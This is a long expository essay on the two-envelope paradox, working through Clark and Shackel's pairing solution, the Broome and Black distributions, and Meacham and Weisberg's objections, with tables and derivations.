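# Clark and Shackel's solution to the two-envelope paradox and its critics

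## The argument for swapping and the cases in which it survives

The two-envelope paradox is a puzzle in probability and decision theory. Someone puts a sum of money into one envelope and twice that sum into another, shuffles them, and lets you pick one. You may then swap it for the other. Nothing distinguishes the two envelopes, so swapping ought to make no difference, but a short calculation appears to show that the other envelope is always worth more than yours. Nalebuff, in *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*, traces the puzzle back to the mathematician Maurice Kraitchik, who in the early 1940s described a bet in which two people compare neckties and the owner of the finer one must give it to the other. Each reasons that he may lose a tie whose value he knows or win a better one, and so thinks that the bet favours him.

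Most of the simple versions of the two-envelope puzzle have easy answers. In *The Two-envelope Paradox* (2000), Clark and Shackel argued that the existing answers all fail for certain cases in which the amounts have no upper limit. They proposed a solution that pairs each possible gain from swapping with its matching loss. Meacham and Weisberg replied in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox* (2003) that this solution is both implausible and unnecessary.

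### The naive argument and its error

Suppose that your envelope contains £100. The other one contains either £200 or £50. You picked at random, so the chances seem even, and the average of £200 and £50 is £125. Chalmers (1994), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, uses the same numbers in dollars, but any amount will do. If you hold x, the other envelope is worth

½ × 2x + ½ × x/2 = 5x/4

on average, which is a quarter more than you have. (Assume throughout that an extra pound is worth the same to you however many you already own.) You can do this calculation without opening anything, so apparently you should exchange one sealed envelope for another. Having done that, you could do the calculation again and exchange them back.

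The mistake in the argument for swapping is to assume that, whatever amount you hold, the other envelope is equally likely to contain twice or half as much. You are equally likely to have picked the larger or the smaller sum, but this is true across all the amounts you might hold, taken together, and need not be true for each one. Suppose you know that the envelopes contain £50 and £100. Your chance of holding the larger sum is still one half, but swapping is certain to double your money if you hold £50 and to halve it if you hold £100. You stand to gain or lose £50. The argument makes this look like a good bet because x, the amount you hold, is £50 when you calculate the gain and £100 when you calculate the loss. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, describes the error as a confusion between the actual amount in your envelope and its expected value, which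 is £75 in this example.

The argument for swapping is sound in a variant of the game where someone fills one envelope, gives it to you, and then tosses a coin to decide whether to put double or half that sum in the other. The two outcomes are equally likely whatever sum you hold, so you should swap. Nalebuff's main version of the puzzle, with players called Ali and Baba, has this form, and Ali, who gets the envelope filled first, has the advantage. In the ordinary game, both envelopes are filled before they are shuffled, so the chance of doubling your money depends on how likely the various pairs of sums were to begin with.

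### What an upper limit does

To show that dependence, let the possible amounts be £1, £2, £4, £8 and so on, as Clark and Shackel do. Let A be the amount in your envelope and B the amount in the other. Let p_n be the probability that A is 2^n and B is 2^(n+1). Because the envelopes are shuffled, p_n is also the probability that A is 2^(n+1) and B is 2^n. The smaller amount is therefore 2^n with probability 2p_n.

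If you hold 2^n, and this is more than £1, the other envelope contains half as much with a probability proportional to p_(n−1), or twice as much with a probability proportional to p_n. The conditional expected gain is the average gain from swapping, given that your envelope holds a stated amount. Its symbol is E(B|A) − A, and for the amount 2^n it works out as

(2^n p_n − 2^(n−1) p_(n−1)) / (p_(n−1) + p_n).

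The expected gain from swapping is positive whenever p_n is more than half of p_(n−1). You gain twice as much if your money doubles as you lose if it halves, so swapping can be worthwhile even when doubling is less likely than halving. The naive argument assumes that p_n and p_(n−1) are equal, which is a stronger condition. Norton (1998) points out in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us* that no proper probability distribution can satisfy it for every n. All the p_n would have to be the same number, and infinitely many copies of a positive number add up to infinity.

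But the probabilities p_n can be equal up to some limit. Suppose the smaller sum is £1, £2, £4 or £8, each with probability 1/4, so that every p_n is 1/8.

| You hold | Probability | The other envelope holds | Conditional expected gain | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 1/8 | £2 | +£1 | +1/8 |
| £2 | 1/4 | £1 or £4 | +£0.50 | +1/8 |
| £4 | 1/4 | £2 or £8 | +£1 | +1/4 |
| £8 | 1/4 | £4 or £16 | +£2 | +1/2 |
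| £16 | 1/8 | £8 | −£8 | −1 |

For £2, £4 and £8, the naive argument correctly gives a gain of 25 per cent. At £16, you are certain to lose £8 by swapping. This loss cancels all the gains, so the last column adds up to zero.

That total is the average of the conditional expected gains, weighted by the probability of each amount. Such an average is called a nested expectation, and this one is written E(E(B|A) − A). It would be zero for any other probabilities too. In terms of p_n, the entries in the last column are p_0, 2p_1 − p_0, 4p_2 − 2p_1, 8p_3 − 4p_2 and −8p_3, so each term is added once and subtracted once. Clark and Shackel show that the same cancellation happens wherever the limit lies.

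One of Nalebuff's readers worked out a further effect of an upper limit when two players look inside their own envelopes and can swap only if both agree. Whoever has the maximum, say £16, will refuse. Someone with £8 can therefore only find a willing partner who has £4, and so should refuse as well. Someone with £4 can then only trade with someone who has £2, and the same reasoning continues through the smaller amounts until nobody trades.

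Real money has an upper limit and a smallest coin, which nobody can halve. This could settle the matter for any envelopes you are likely to meet. Chalmers thought it too quick as an answer to the mathematical puzzle, and he seems right, since the faulty reasoning does not involve the limit on the world's money supply.

### No limit, but a finite average

Without the limit, the table has no bottom row, so no single large loss offsets all the gains. The total is now an infinite series, so we need to define its sum. A partial sum is the total of the first n terms. If the partial sums approach some number, the series converges, and that number is its sum. For ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, the partial sums are ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, and the sum is 1.

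Clark and Shackel give an example in which the smaller amount is £1 with probability 2p_0 = 1/2 and, for every n from 1 upwards, £2^n with probability 2p_n = (1/3)^n. The probabilities add up to 1, and the average amount in your envelope, E(A), is £3.75. If you hold £1, you gain £1 by swapping. If you hold £2, the other envelope contains £2.20 on average. If you hold £4 or more, the other envelope is three times as likely to contain half your amount as double it, so on average you lose an eighth of your amount by swapping.

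The last column of the table shows each of these multiplied by its probability. The gains are 1/4 (for £1) and 1/12 (for £2), which add up to 1/3. The losses are 1/9, 2/27, 4/81 and so on, each two-thirds of the one before. They also add up to 1/3, so the infinitely many losses together cancel the gains. The partial sums are 1/4, 1/3, 2/9, 4/27, …, and they approach zero.

This was bound to happen once E(A) was finite. Stop the calculation after the amount 2^k and nearly everything cancels, as it did in the table, except for one leftover term: 2^k p_k. These leftovers are the partial sums of the nested expectation. Now E(A) is equal to

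3 × (p_0 + 2p_1 + 4p_2 + 8p_3 + …),

because each pair of sums puts 2^n in your envelope with probability p_n and 2^(n+1) there with the same probability. The terms inside the brackets are those same leftovers. If their total is finite they must dwindle to nothing, and then the average gain from swapping is zero. Chalmers proves the corresponding result for amounts that vary continuously.

The order in which gains and losses are added also helps explain why a finite average prevents the paradox, and it matters later in this report. The possible gains and losses, listed one outcome at a time, are +p_0, −p_0, +2p_1, −2p_1, +4p_2, −4p_2, and so on. The sum of a series with both positive and negative terms can depend on the order in which they are added. The standard example is 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which sums to about 0.693. The same terms sum to half that if each positive term is followed by two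 negative ones.

Rearranging a series cannot change its sum if the series converges absolutely, which means that it still converges after you make every term positive. For the list of gains and losses, making every term positive gives a total of two-thirds of E(A), or £2.50 in the example. So the list converges absolutely if and only if E(A) is finite, which Clark and Shackel prove as a lemma. When E(A) is finite, you can group the outcomes by what is in your envelope, by what is in the other one, or by the total in both, and the sum is always zero. The textbook definition of expected value, as Ackermans states it, applies only to absolutely convergent series, so it covers these cases.

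### Broome's distribution

Broome (1995) showed in *The two-envelope paradox* that specifying the probabilities properly does not always remove the problem. In his example, the smaller amount is 2^n with probability (1/3)(2/3)^n, so 2p_0 is 1/3, 2p_1 is 2/9, 2p_2 is 4/27, and each pair of sums is two-thirds as likely as the pair below it. These probabilities add up to 1. You could produce them by tossing a coin with a one-in-three chance of heads until it lands heads, doubling the smaller amount for every tail.

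If you hold £1, you gain by swapping. If you hold any larger amount x, the other envelope contains half of it with probability 3/5 and double with probability 2/5. On average it is worth

3/5 × x/2 + 2/5 × 2x = 11x/10.

If your envelope holds £4, for instance, the expected value of the other is £4.40. You are more likely to lose than to gain by swapping, whereas the naive argument assumes even chances. But the conclusion is the same. Whatever you hold, you expect to do better with the other envelope, though by 10 per cent instead of 25.

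With Broome's numbers, the average amount in your envelope is infinite. The terms in the formula for E(A) are 1/2, 2/3, 8/9, 32/27, …, each a third larger than the last, so their sum grows without limit. The partial sums of the average gain from swapping, which start at 1/6, 2/9 and 8/27, also grow without limit.

Broome's distribution belongs to a family that Norton describes, in which each pair is k times as likely as the pair below it, so that p_n = ½(1 − k)k^n. Broome's has k = 2/3. If k lies between 1/2 and 1, swapping is favourable for every amount. As k approaches 1, the expected gain on amounts above £1 approaches the naive 25 per cent but never reaches it. At k = 0.9 it is about 21 per cent. When k is less than 1/2, E(A) is finite and you expect to lose by swapping any amount above £1.

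No distribution can give you both an expected gain for every amount and a finite average. A gain for every amount requires each p_n to be more than half of the one before, so p_0, 2p_1, 4p_2 and so on increase at every step, and their total cannot be finite. Ackermans proves this without restricting the amounts to powers of 2. Nalebuff, who had already constructed an unbounded case of this sort, blamed the infinite expectation and called it a "monstrous hypothesis". That may be right, but it doesn't identify which step in the reasoning fails when the expectation is infinite.

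### Looking inside and not looking

In the peeking case, you see the amount in your envelope before you choose whether to swap. Suppose you find £16, with Broome's probabilities. The other envelope then holds either £8 or £32, and is worth £17.60 on average. As Meacham and Weisberg point out, this average is a sum of two terms, so it doesn't involve an infinite series or depend on the order of adding.

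The advice to swap can look suspicious even here, because the other player might peek too. Norton replies by imagining many rounds of the game and selecting those in which you have £16. In those rounds you gain £1.60 on average by swapping, and the other player loses as much. The game as a whole is still fair, because the asymmetry comes from selecting rounds by the contents of your own envelope. If you privately see £16 while the other player privately sees £32, you expect to gain £1.60 and they expect to gain £3.20. Both calculations can be correct, because you average over the rounds in which you have £16 and they average over the rounds in which they have £32.

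In the sealed case you don't know how much your envelope holds. Each amount is as likely to be in your envelope as in the other, which is a strong reason to be indifferent between them. Dietrich and List (2005), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, hold that you should be indifferent before opening your envelope and should switch after opening it, and that these positions don't contradict each other logically.

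You know without opening your envelope that you would want to swap no matter what you found in it, so it seems to follow that you should swap now. But if you start from the contents of the other envelope, it seems to follow just as well that you should keep what you have. Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, rejects the step from favoring a swap given any particular amount to favoring a swap overall. Others have dismissed infinite expectations as absurd, which would rule out Broome's example, where the average gain from swapping is infinite. Clark and Shackel answered them by finding a distribution for which that average is finite and still greater than zero.

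## Clark and Shackel's solution: pair each gain with its matching loss

Clark and Shackel credit their distribution to Robert Black. As with Broome's distribution, you expect to gain by swapping, whatever amount you hold. They used it to answer writers such as Paul Castell and Diderik Batens, who reject infinite expectations.

### An average gain of 7/12

As before, p_n is the probability that you hold £2^n and the other envelope holds £2^(n+1), and also the probability of the reverse. In Black's distribution p_0 is 1/12, and for every n from 1 upwards

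p_n = ½p_(n−1) + ½(1/4)^n.

So p_1 is 1/24 + 1/8, which is 1/6, and the next two values are 11/96 and 25/384. The smaller amount is £1 with probability 1/6, £2 with probability 1/3, £4 with probability 11/48, and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1. (A later passage of the paper has p_(n+1) on the left with the right-hand side one step behind, and Meacham and Weisberg repeat the slip. Applied from n = 0, that version would make the probabilities add up to 3. Clark and Shackel print the formula correctly in their reply of 2003, *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*.)

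You could produce this distribution by drawing one ball from each of a series of boxes until you get a white one, doubling the smaller amount for every black ball. The first box has one white ball and five black, the second has two white and three black, and the third has eleven white and thirteen black. In each later box, the number of white balls is three more than twice the number in the previous box, and the number of black balls is one more than twice the previous number.

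Clark and Shackel define each probability from the one before. A direct formula, derived here, makes it easier to see why the average gain is finite. Multiply both sides of the definition by 2^n, and it becomes

2^n p_n = 2^(n−1) p_(n−1) + ½(1/2)^n.

The quantity 2^n p_n therefore starts at 1/12 and grows by 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16. After n steps it has reached 7/12 − ½(1/2)^n, so

p_n = (7/12)/2^n − ½/4^n.

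If you hold £1, you are certain to gain £1. If you hold £2^n, with n at least 1, the conditional expected gain is 2/(7 − 10/2^n).

| You hold | Probability | Chance that the other envelope holds double | Conditional expected gain | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 1/12 | 1 | £1 | 1/12 |
| £2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | £1 | 1/4 |
| £4 | 9/32 | 11/27 | 4/9, or £0.44 | 1/8 |
| £8 | 23/128 | 25/69 | 8/23, or £0.35 | 1/16 |
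| £16 | 51/512 | 53/153 | 16/51, or £0.31 | 1/32 |

Swapping is worthwhile whenever your chance of doubling is more than one in three. In Broome's example, you expect to gain 10 per cent on any amount above £1, so the gain in pounds grows with the amount. In Black's, the chance of doubling falls towards one in three but never reaches it. You expect to gain 11 per cent on £4 but only 2 per cent on £16, and the gain in pounds shrinks towards 2/7, about 29p. This gain is never more than £1, so its average can't be infinite. The last column adds up to 1/12 + ½ = 7/12, so on this calculation you gain about 58p on average by exchanging one sealed envelope for the other.

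### One set of outcomes, three averages

The 58p figure comes from grouping the outcomes by the amount in your own envelope. The grid below shows the outcomes in which neither envelope holds more than £16. Each entry is the gain or loss from swapping, multiplied by its probability.

| | Other holds £1 | Other holds £2 | Other holds £4 | Other holds £8 | Other holds £16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
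| You hold £1 | | +1/12 | | | |
| You hold £2 | −1/12 | | +1/3 | | |
| You hold £4 | | −1/3 | | +11/24 | |
| You hold £8 | | | −11/24 | | +25/48 |
| You hold £16 | | | | −25/48 | |

Adding along the rows gives 1/12, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, as in the previous table. (The row for £16 continues off the edge of the grid with a gain of 53/96.) This is the nested expectation E(E(B|A) − A). Adding down the columns groups the outcomes by what is in the other envelope. This is E(B − E(A|B)), and it gives the same figures, but negative. You can also add each gain to the equal loss diagonally opposite. Those two outcomes have the same total in the two envelopes, £3 or £6 or £12, so this is E(E(B − A|A + B)), the average gain grouped by the total.

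| Outcomes grouped by | Partial sums | Average gain from swapping |
|---|---|---|
| the amount in your envelope (rows) | 1/12, 1/3, 11/24, 25/48, … | +7/12 |
| the amount in the other envelope (columns) | −1/12, −1/3, −11/24, −25/48, … | −7/12 |
| the total in both (diagonal pairs) | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |

Shackel (2007) points out in *Paradoxes of Probability* that you should obviously be indifferent between the envelopes. We still need to explain how an apparently correct use of decision theory can give the wrong answer, and then the opposite wrong answer.

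### The missing loss

Clark and Shackel base their explanation on the partial sums. Suppose you add up the rows and stop after the one for £8. Your sum includes the outcome in which you hold £8 and the other envelope holds £16, which contributes a gain of 25/48. The matching loss, from the outcome in which you hold £16 and the other envelope holds £8, is in the next row. Everything else cancels, so the partial sum is 25/48. Adding the next row brings in the missing loss, but also a new gain of 53/96, whose matching loss is one row further down.

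However many complete rows you add, one gain is left without a matching loss. If E(A) were finite, this gain would shrink to zero as you added more rows, but in Black's example it grows towards 7/12, so the sum is 7/12. If you add complete columns instead, one loss is always left over, and the sum is −7/12.

The matching loss appears when the amounts have a limit. Suppose the smaller amount can't be more than £1,024, and scale up the remaining probabilities slightly so that they add up to 1. You then have about one chance in 1,755 of holding £2,048, in which case you lose £1,024 by swapping. On average that costs you 58p, which cancels all the gains. A higher limit makes the loss bigger and rarer, but it still costs about 58p on average. With no limit, there is no largest amount, so this loss never occurs.

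This explains why the three results differ, but not which of them is right. Clark and Shackel argue for grouping by total, partly by elimination. It can't matter which envelope you call A, so any reason for grouping by the contents of yours is an equally good reason for grouping by the contents of the other. The results of those two groupings are negatives of each other, so they can't both be right unless both are zero. In this example neither is zero, which leaves the grouping by total.

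They also have a positive argument for that grouping. The rules of the game guarantee that wherever you can hold 2^n against 2^(n+1), you can with equal probability hold 2^(n+1) against 2^n. If you group by the total, every partial sum includes both of these outcomes or neither. If you stop after the row for £8, you are in effect calculating the average for a game in which you might hold £8 against £16 but never £16 against £8, and nobody has offered you that game. Clark and Shackel think of the unlimited game as an extension of limited ones, so they expect each finite stage of the calculation to have the symmetry of the game itself. (They don't ask this of the variant in which someone draws the second amount after the first, where swapping really is favourable.)

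The elimination argument is convincing against the rows and the columns, but it supports zero only if we also assume that one of the groupings must be right. Norton, whom Clark and Shackel do not cite, had described the same three groupings two years earlier. He concluded that all three results, including zero, were illusions, because the series of individual gains and losses does not converge. But the row and column sums in his examples are infinite, and he did not deal with a case like Black's, in which they are finite.

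If you group the outcomes so that the gains stay two ahead of the losses instead of one, the partial sums approach 7/6. Clark and Shackel say that you can get any number by regrouping the terms, but that is too strong for this distribution. Every early gain and loss is eventually included, and these cancel, leaving a whole number of late gains or losses, each close to 7/12. The possible answers are therefore the whole-number multiples of 7/12. This helps Clark and Shackel's case, because it suggests that the 58p measures how many more gains than losses have been counted and has little to do with the value of swapping.

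### Which distributions are paradoxical

Clark and Shackel consider two other expressions for the average gain. One is E(B − A), which takes the outcomes one at a time. For Black's distribution, its partial sums are 1/12, 0, 1/3, 0, 11/24, 0 and so on, which do not converge. The other is E(B) − E(A), which subtracts one infinite average from another. Neither has a value, and Clark and Shackel set both aside because, they argue, you need only choose between expectations that do.

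Others had treated the fact that E(B − A) has no value as the solution. Clark and Shackel attribute this view to two 1997 papers, one by Alexander and Michael Scott and one by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. Clark and Shackel reply that E(E(B|A) − A) still has a definite value, so a solution must explain why you shouldn't act on it. Ackermans has since proved that E(B − A) is zero whenever it has a value. If the value is a finite number c, relabelling the envelopes turns it into −c without changing the game, so c must be zero. He rules out infinite values separately. His result fits Clark and Shackel's answer but can't establish it for Black's distribution, where E(B − A) has no value.

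The result in each case depends on 2^n p_n, the gain left over after the row for £2^n. When E(A) is infinite, there are four possibilities.

| As n grows, 2^n p_n | Grouped by your envelope | Grouped by the other | Grouped by the total | Clark and Shackel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tends to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | no paradox |
| tends to a positive number x | +x | −x | 0 | best paradoxical case |
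| grows without limit | +∞ | −∞ | 0 | unbounded paradoxical case |
| oscillates | no sum | no sum | 0 | no paradox |

Broome's distribution is an unbounded paradoxical case. You could dispute that "infinity" counts as the sum of a series, and so try to escape the paradox by denying that the average gain exists. You can't do that with Black's distribution, because its series approaches 7/12 and so clearly has a sum. Clark and Shackel therefore call cases like Black's "best".

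Both envelopes can have infinite averages without producing a paradox. In Clark and Shackel's example, the smaller amount is £2^n with probability (1/2)^(n−1)/(n+1) for n from 1 upwards, and £1 with the remaining probability. The leftover gain is then 1/(n+1) for each such n, which tends to zero, but so slowly that E(A) is still infinite. All three groupings give zero, and so does E(B − A) if you add the outcomes in their natural order.

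In one oscillating case, the smaller amount is £1, £2, £4, £8 and so on, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/16, 1/8 and so on, each pair of probabilities being a quarter of the previous pair. The leftover gain alternates forever between 1/8 and 1/2. Only the grouping by total has a sum, so no other sum conflicts with it.

A best paradoxical case need not have an expected gain for every amount. In another of Clark and Shackel's examples, each pair of sums is half as likely as the pair below it, which is Norton's family with k = 1/2. You could produce it with Broome's coin-tossing method, but with a fair coin. A quarter of the time you hold £1 and gain £1 by swapping. If you hold any larger amount, your expected gain is zero. Swapping therefore gives an average gain of 25p if you group the outcomes by the amount in your own envelope, and an average loss of 25p if you group them by the amount in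 the other.

The same thing can happen when the amounts vary continuously. If the smaller amount s has probability density 2/(π(s² + 1)), Clark and Shackel calculate that the average gain is about 22p. They also point out that a continuous example of Broome's, with density 1/(s + 1)², has a finite average gain. That gain is about 35p, so Broome's example, published in 1995, was already a best paradoxical case. They conjecture that continuous amounts raise no new difficulties, but they only sketch a proof.

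### Why this is not the St. Petersburg paradox again

The St. Petersburg gamble pays £2^n with probability 1/2^n, for every n from 1 upwards. Each possible prize adds £1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would stake their savings on it. Broome connected this paradox with the two-envelope paradox, as did Arntzenius and McCarthy. Clark and Shackel think this was a mistake. In the St. Petersburg paradox, a single calculation gives a result that people are unwilling to act on. With the envelopes, everyone agrees on what to do, and the puzzle is that one way of calculating the average gain from switching gives a nonzero result. In the best paradoxical cases that average is finite, so an infinite average gain can't be what makes them paradoxical.

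One objection is that each envelope is worth an infinite amount on average, so adding 58p makes no difference. Chalmers once attributed the conflict to "the strange behaviour of infinity", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* (2025) gives much the same answer: if both expected values are infinite, neither is greater. Clark and Shackel reply by changing the payments so that you never keep an envelope. If you decline to swap, you get nothing, and if you swap, you receive the amount you would have gained or pay the amount you would have lost. Declining is now worth zero, so you are no longer comparing two infinite values. Grouping by the contents of your envelope still gives an average gain of 58p.

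The average size of the payment, regardless of who pays whom, is still infinite, because it is two-thirds of E(A). The gains and the losses each add up to infinity, and you get 7/12 only by combining them in a particular order. Black's distribution therefore avoids the objection to an infinite average gain, but not the objection to infinite totals of gains and losses.

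## Meacham and Weisberg's objections and Clark and Shackel's reply

Meacham and Weisberg start from those infinite totals. They hold that the expected value of swapping in Black's example is undefined in standard decision theory, so there are no rival averages to choose between. They argue that Clark and Shackel revised decision theory unnecessarily and contradicted it in the peeking case. Clark and Shackel replied that they had used only standard theory.

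### Does swapping have an expected value?

Meacham and Weisberg define the expected utility of an act as the sum of probability times utility over all its possible outcomes. If there are infinitely many outcomes and the series doesn't converge absolutely, the expected utility is undefined. In Black's example, the series of individual gains and losses from swapping doesn't converge absolutely, so Meacham and Weisberg conclude that decision theory "does not rank swapping against sticking".

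Like Clark and Shackel, Meacham and Weisberg overstate what reordering can do. They say it can make this series converge to any value, but the terms don't shrink to zero, so they have no sum in any order when added one at a time. This mistake doesn't weaken their argument.

Clark and Shackel reply that ordinary convergence is enough. They cite their example in which the leftover gain 2^n p_n is 1/(n+1). Summed in their natural order, the gains and losses converge to zero, though not absolutely. On their view, decision theory then implies that you should be indifferent.

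Clark and Shackel also say that decision theory takes its expectations from probability theory, but textbooks such as LibreTexts' *Expected Value of Discrete Random Variables* require absolute convergence, as their critics do. This condition is needed because the outcomes of a gamble don't come in any particular order. If the terms in Clark and Shackel's own example are reordered to list two gains for every loss, every gain and loss still appears exactly once, but the sum changes from zero to about 69p (calculated for this report).

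There is still something to be said for the zero. If you played that game over and over, always swapping, your average gain per round would become more and more likely to be close to zero, and not to 69p. This is the behaviour that the weak law of large numbers describes. It holds for every gamble with a finite expected value and for some gambles without one. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, used it to define a "weak expectation" for gambles such as the Pasadena game, whose possible payoffs contribute the terms of the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

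For the envelopes, swapping has a weak expectation exactly when 2^n p_n tends to zero, and the weak expectation is then zero. (This result is also derived here.) Clark and Shackel found that E(B − A) converges to zero in the same case, so their looser notion of expected value has a sound basis there. Swapping has no weak expectation under Black's distribution, where 2^n p_n tends to 7/12. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation, a long-run average, can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

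The argument about absolute convergence therefore matters less than either side suggests. E(B − A) has no value under either definition in Black's example, and the remaining dispute is whether decision theory may use a nested expectation instead.

### What the nested expectation measures

Meacham and Weisberg object that anyone who uses nested expectations needs a new theory to justify them. Each term of an ordinary expected utility stands for one possible outcome, but each term of a nested expectation usually averages two, such as finding £2 when the other envelope holds £4 and finding £4 when the other holds £2.

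Clark and Shackel answer that E(B|A) − A is a random variable, meaning a number whose value depends on chance, and that random variables have expectations in standard probability theory. Working out an expected value by first supposing that something is the case is routine, and much of the earlier literature on the envelopes had done it. (They also tell their critics to strike out the word "absolutely" from the remark that the three nested series converge absolutely. In Black's example the remark was correct. The row totals are all positive, the column totals are all negative and the diagonal totals are all zero.)

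So 7/12 is a genuine expectation, but it doesn't follow that it is the expected gain from swapping. The rule connecting them is E(E(X|Y)) = E(X), which Clark and Shackel list among their standard theorems for well-behaved cases. It lets you calculate E(X) in stages when E(X) has a value. Here X is B − A, and E(B − A) has no value, so the calculation in stages produces a number that can't be the expected gain.

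According to Ackermans, E(B|A) − A is the gain you would expect from swapping once you had seen the contents of your envelope, and its average is your present expectation of that later opinion. In Black's example, you expect to value a swap at 58p after looking in your own envelope and at −58p after looking in the other one. Both forecasts can be true because they concern opinions based on different information. Ackermans attributes the disappointment to the infinite average amount in the envelope, since any finite sum you find is less than you expected.

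This seems to me the best account of the nested expectations, and it doesn't require deciding how to group the outcomes. But Ackermans points out that if you accept it, you must give up either distributions like Black's or a principle stated by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. The principle is that the value you place on an option now should match your expectation of the value you will place on it later.

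### Symmetry and causal structure

Clark and Shackel object that calling the expected value undefined "is a way of ignoring the problem". Everyone agrees that you should be indifferent between the sealed envelopes, but a theory that doesn't rank them doesn't imply indifference. Their own theory implies it by requiring every partial sum to have the symmetry of the game, which happens only when the terms are grouped by the total in the two envelopes.

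Meacham and Weisberg doubt that anyone needs to accept this requirement. The complete list of gains and losses is symmetrical, since every gain has an equal and equally probable loss, but this doesn't show that the partial sums must be symmetrical too. A person who wanted to group by the contents of their own envelope would deny that each partial sum must contain matching pairs. Meacham and Weisberg also argue that if the symmetry of the game is a reason to treat the envelopes alike, it is already a reason to be indifferent. They say that applying it to a choice between averages adds an "unmotivated mathematical epicycle".

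Clark and Shackel reply that they know of nobody who prefers to group by one envelope. They repeat that anyone who did would have just as much reason to group by the other, and so would have to recommend both swapping and not swapping. This answers such an opponent, but Meacham and Weisberg accept none of the three groupings as the expected utility of swapping.

Clark and Shackel's reply to the charge of a needless detour is more ambitious. They think that their method explains which grouping to use when groupings disagree, and that the right one reflects how the amounts came about. They draw an analogy with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put £1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind an open box containing £1,000. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there, but can't cause it to be there. Some philosophers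 responded by modifying decision theory to take account of what your choice can cause. Clark and Shackel want a similar constraint on averages, though they admit that the analogy is inexact. They also worry that, in practice, an economist who averages in stages might not notice a case like Black's, because the answer would be an ordinary finite number.

Clark and Shackel's test is a two-stage version of the game. Someone first draws the amount for your envelope, making it £1 with probability p_0 and £2^n with probability p_(n−1) + p_n. If it is £1, the other envelope gets £2. Otherwise the other envelope gets half or double your amount, with odds of p_(n−1) to p_n. Clark and Shackel say that you should swap in this version, because grouping by your own envelope follows the order in which the amounts were set, and that the average gain really is 7/12. They object that Meacham and Weisberg's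 theory gives no recommendation in either game.

But the two games have the same probabilities throughout, as a few entries show.

| You hold, other holds | Shuffled envelopes | Two-stage game |
|---|---|---|
| £2, £4 | ½ × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 |
| £4, £2 | ½ × 1/3 = 1/6 | 9/32 × 16/27 = 1/6 |
| £4, £8 | ½ × 11/48 = 11/96 | 9/32 × 11/27 = 11/96 |
| £8, £4 | ½ × 11/48 = 11/96 | 23/128 × 44/69 = 11/96 |

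A thousand rounds of one game have the same possible results as a thousand rounds of the other, with the same probabilities, so there is no extra 58p to collect in the two-stage game. Now suppose the other envelope's amount came first and yours second, with the same odds. The table would not change, but by Clark and Shackel's reasoning you should refuse to swap. You would have to find out the history of the envelopes before choosing, even though you would learn nothing from it about what is in them.

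Clark and Shackel think of unlimited games as extensions of limited ones, and the limited versions of these two games differ. If the two-stage draw for your envelope stops at £8, the other envelope can still hold £16, and swapping gains you something on average. If the shuffled game stops at any limit, swapping gains you nothing on average. But the limited games have different probabilities, and that difference disappears when the limit is removed, so it gives no reason to treat the unlimited games differently. Newcomb's problem gives no such reason either. In that problem your choice is evidence about the contents of a box, but a decision to swap envelopes is neither evidence about their contents nor a cause of them, in either version.

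Chunghyoung Lee (2013), in *The Two-envelope Paradox: Asymmetrical Cases*, considers a related game where a fair coin decides whether the second envelope gets double or half the amount in the first. Swapping is right in this game if the expected amounts are finite, but Lee argues that when they are infinite, the usual reasons for swapping fail and the second envelope is not preferable. If he is right, the case for swapping in Clark and Shackel's variant looks even weaker, since both envelopes there have the same probabilities.

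### Choosing after you have looked

Suppose you open your envelope and find £4. With Black's probabilities, the other envelope is worth £40/9, or about £4.44, on average. This average is a sum of only two terms, and Meacham and Weisberg say you should swap. Clark and Shackel reply that you should be indifferent unless you find £1, because looking doesn't affect whether swapping is better on average.

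In their original paper, Clark and Shackel compare the peeker to someone who tries to predict the verdicts in criminal trials after hearing only the defence. That person would do better to ignore the evidence and predict that most defendants will be found guilty. The comparison seems to me to fail. The person's mistake is to forget that they have heard only one side, whereas the figure of £4.44 is already based on everything you know, including how you came to know it. Clark and Shackel themselves accept that if you looked only at the rounds in which you found a given amount, swapping would probably have paid.

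Meacham and Weisberg object that an average over all amounts is irrelevant once you know the amount in your envelope. They note that with some distributions you should swap some amounts and keep others. Clark and Shackel concede that looking would matter then, but doubt that such a distribution could apply to the two envelopes. However, their own paper includes one, in an example with an average of £3.75, where you expect to gain by swapping £1 or £2 and to lose by swapping anything more. Someone who looks and swaps only those two amounts gains 33p a round.

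For distributions like Black's, the reply also argues that if swapping brings an expected gain on any amount above £1, it does so on all of them, so their average must be positive. It says that this average, with £1 set aside, is zero, and concludes that the expected gain on every larger amount must be zero too. The arithmetic, checked here, is wrong. On Clark and Shackel's theory, the average over all amounts, including £1, is zero. Finding £1 contributes a gain of 1/12, so the larger amounts would have to contribute a total of −1/12. By the same reasoning, you should then expect to lose on every amount above £1, and should refuse to swap £4 instead of being indifferent, although the two-term calculation gives a gain of 44p.

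Clark and Shackel also describe a repeated game in which you look in your envelope each round and may pay to swap. The fee is £1 if you find £1, and otherwise a quarter of your expected gain. They say that always swapping is likely to lose you money, and more likely the longer you play. To support this, they add a second player who looks in the other envelope on the same terms. Since both players pay fees, they can't both profit from the exchange.

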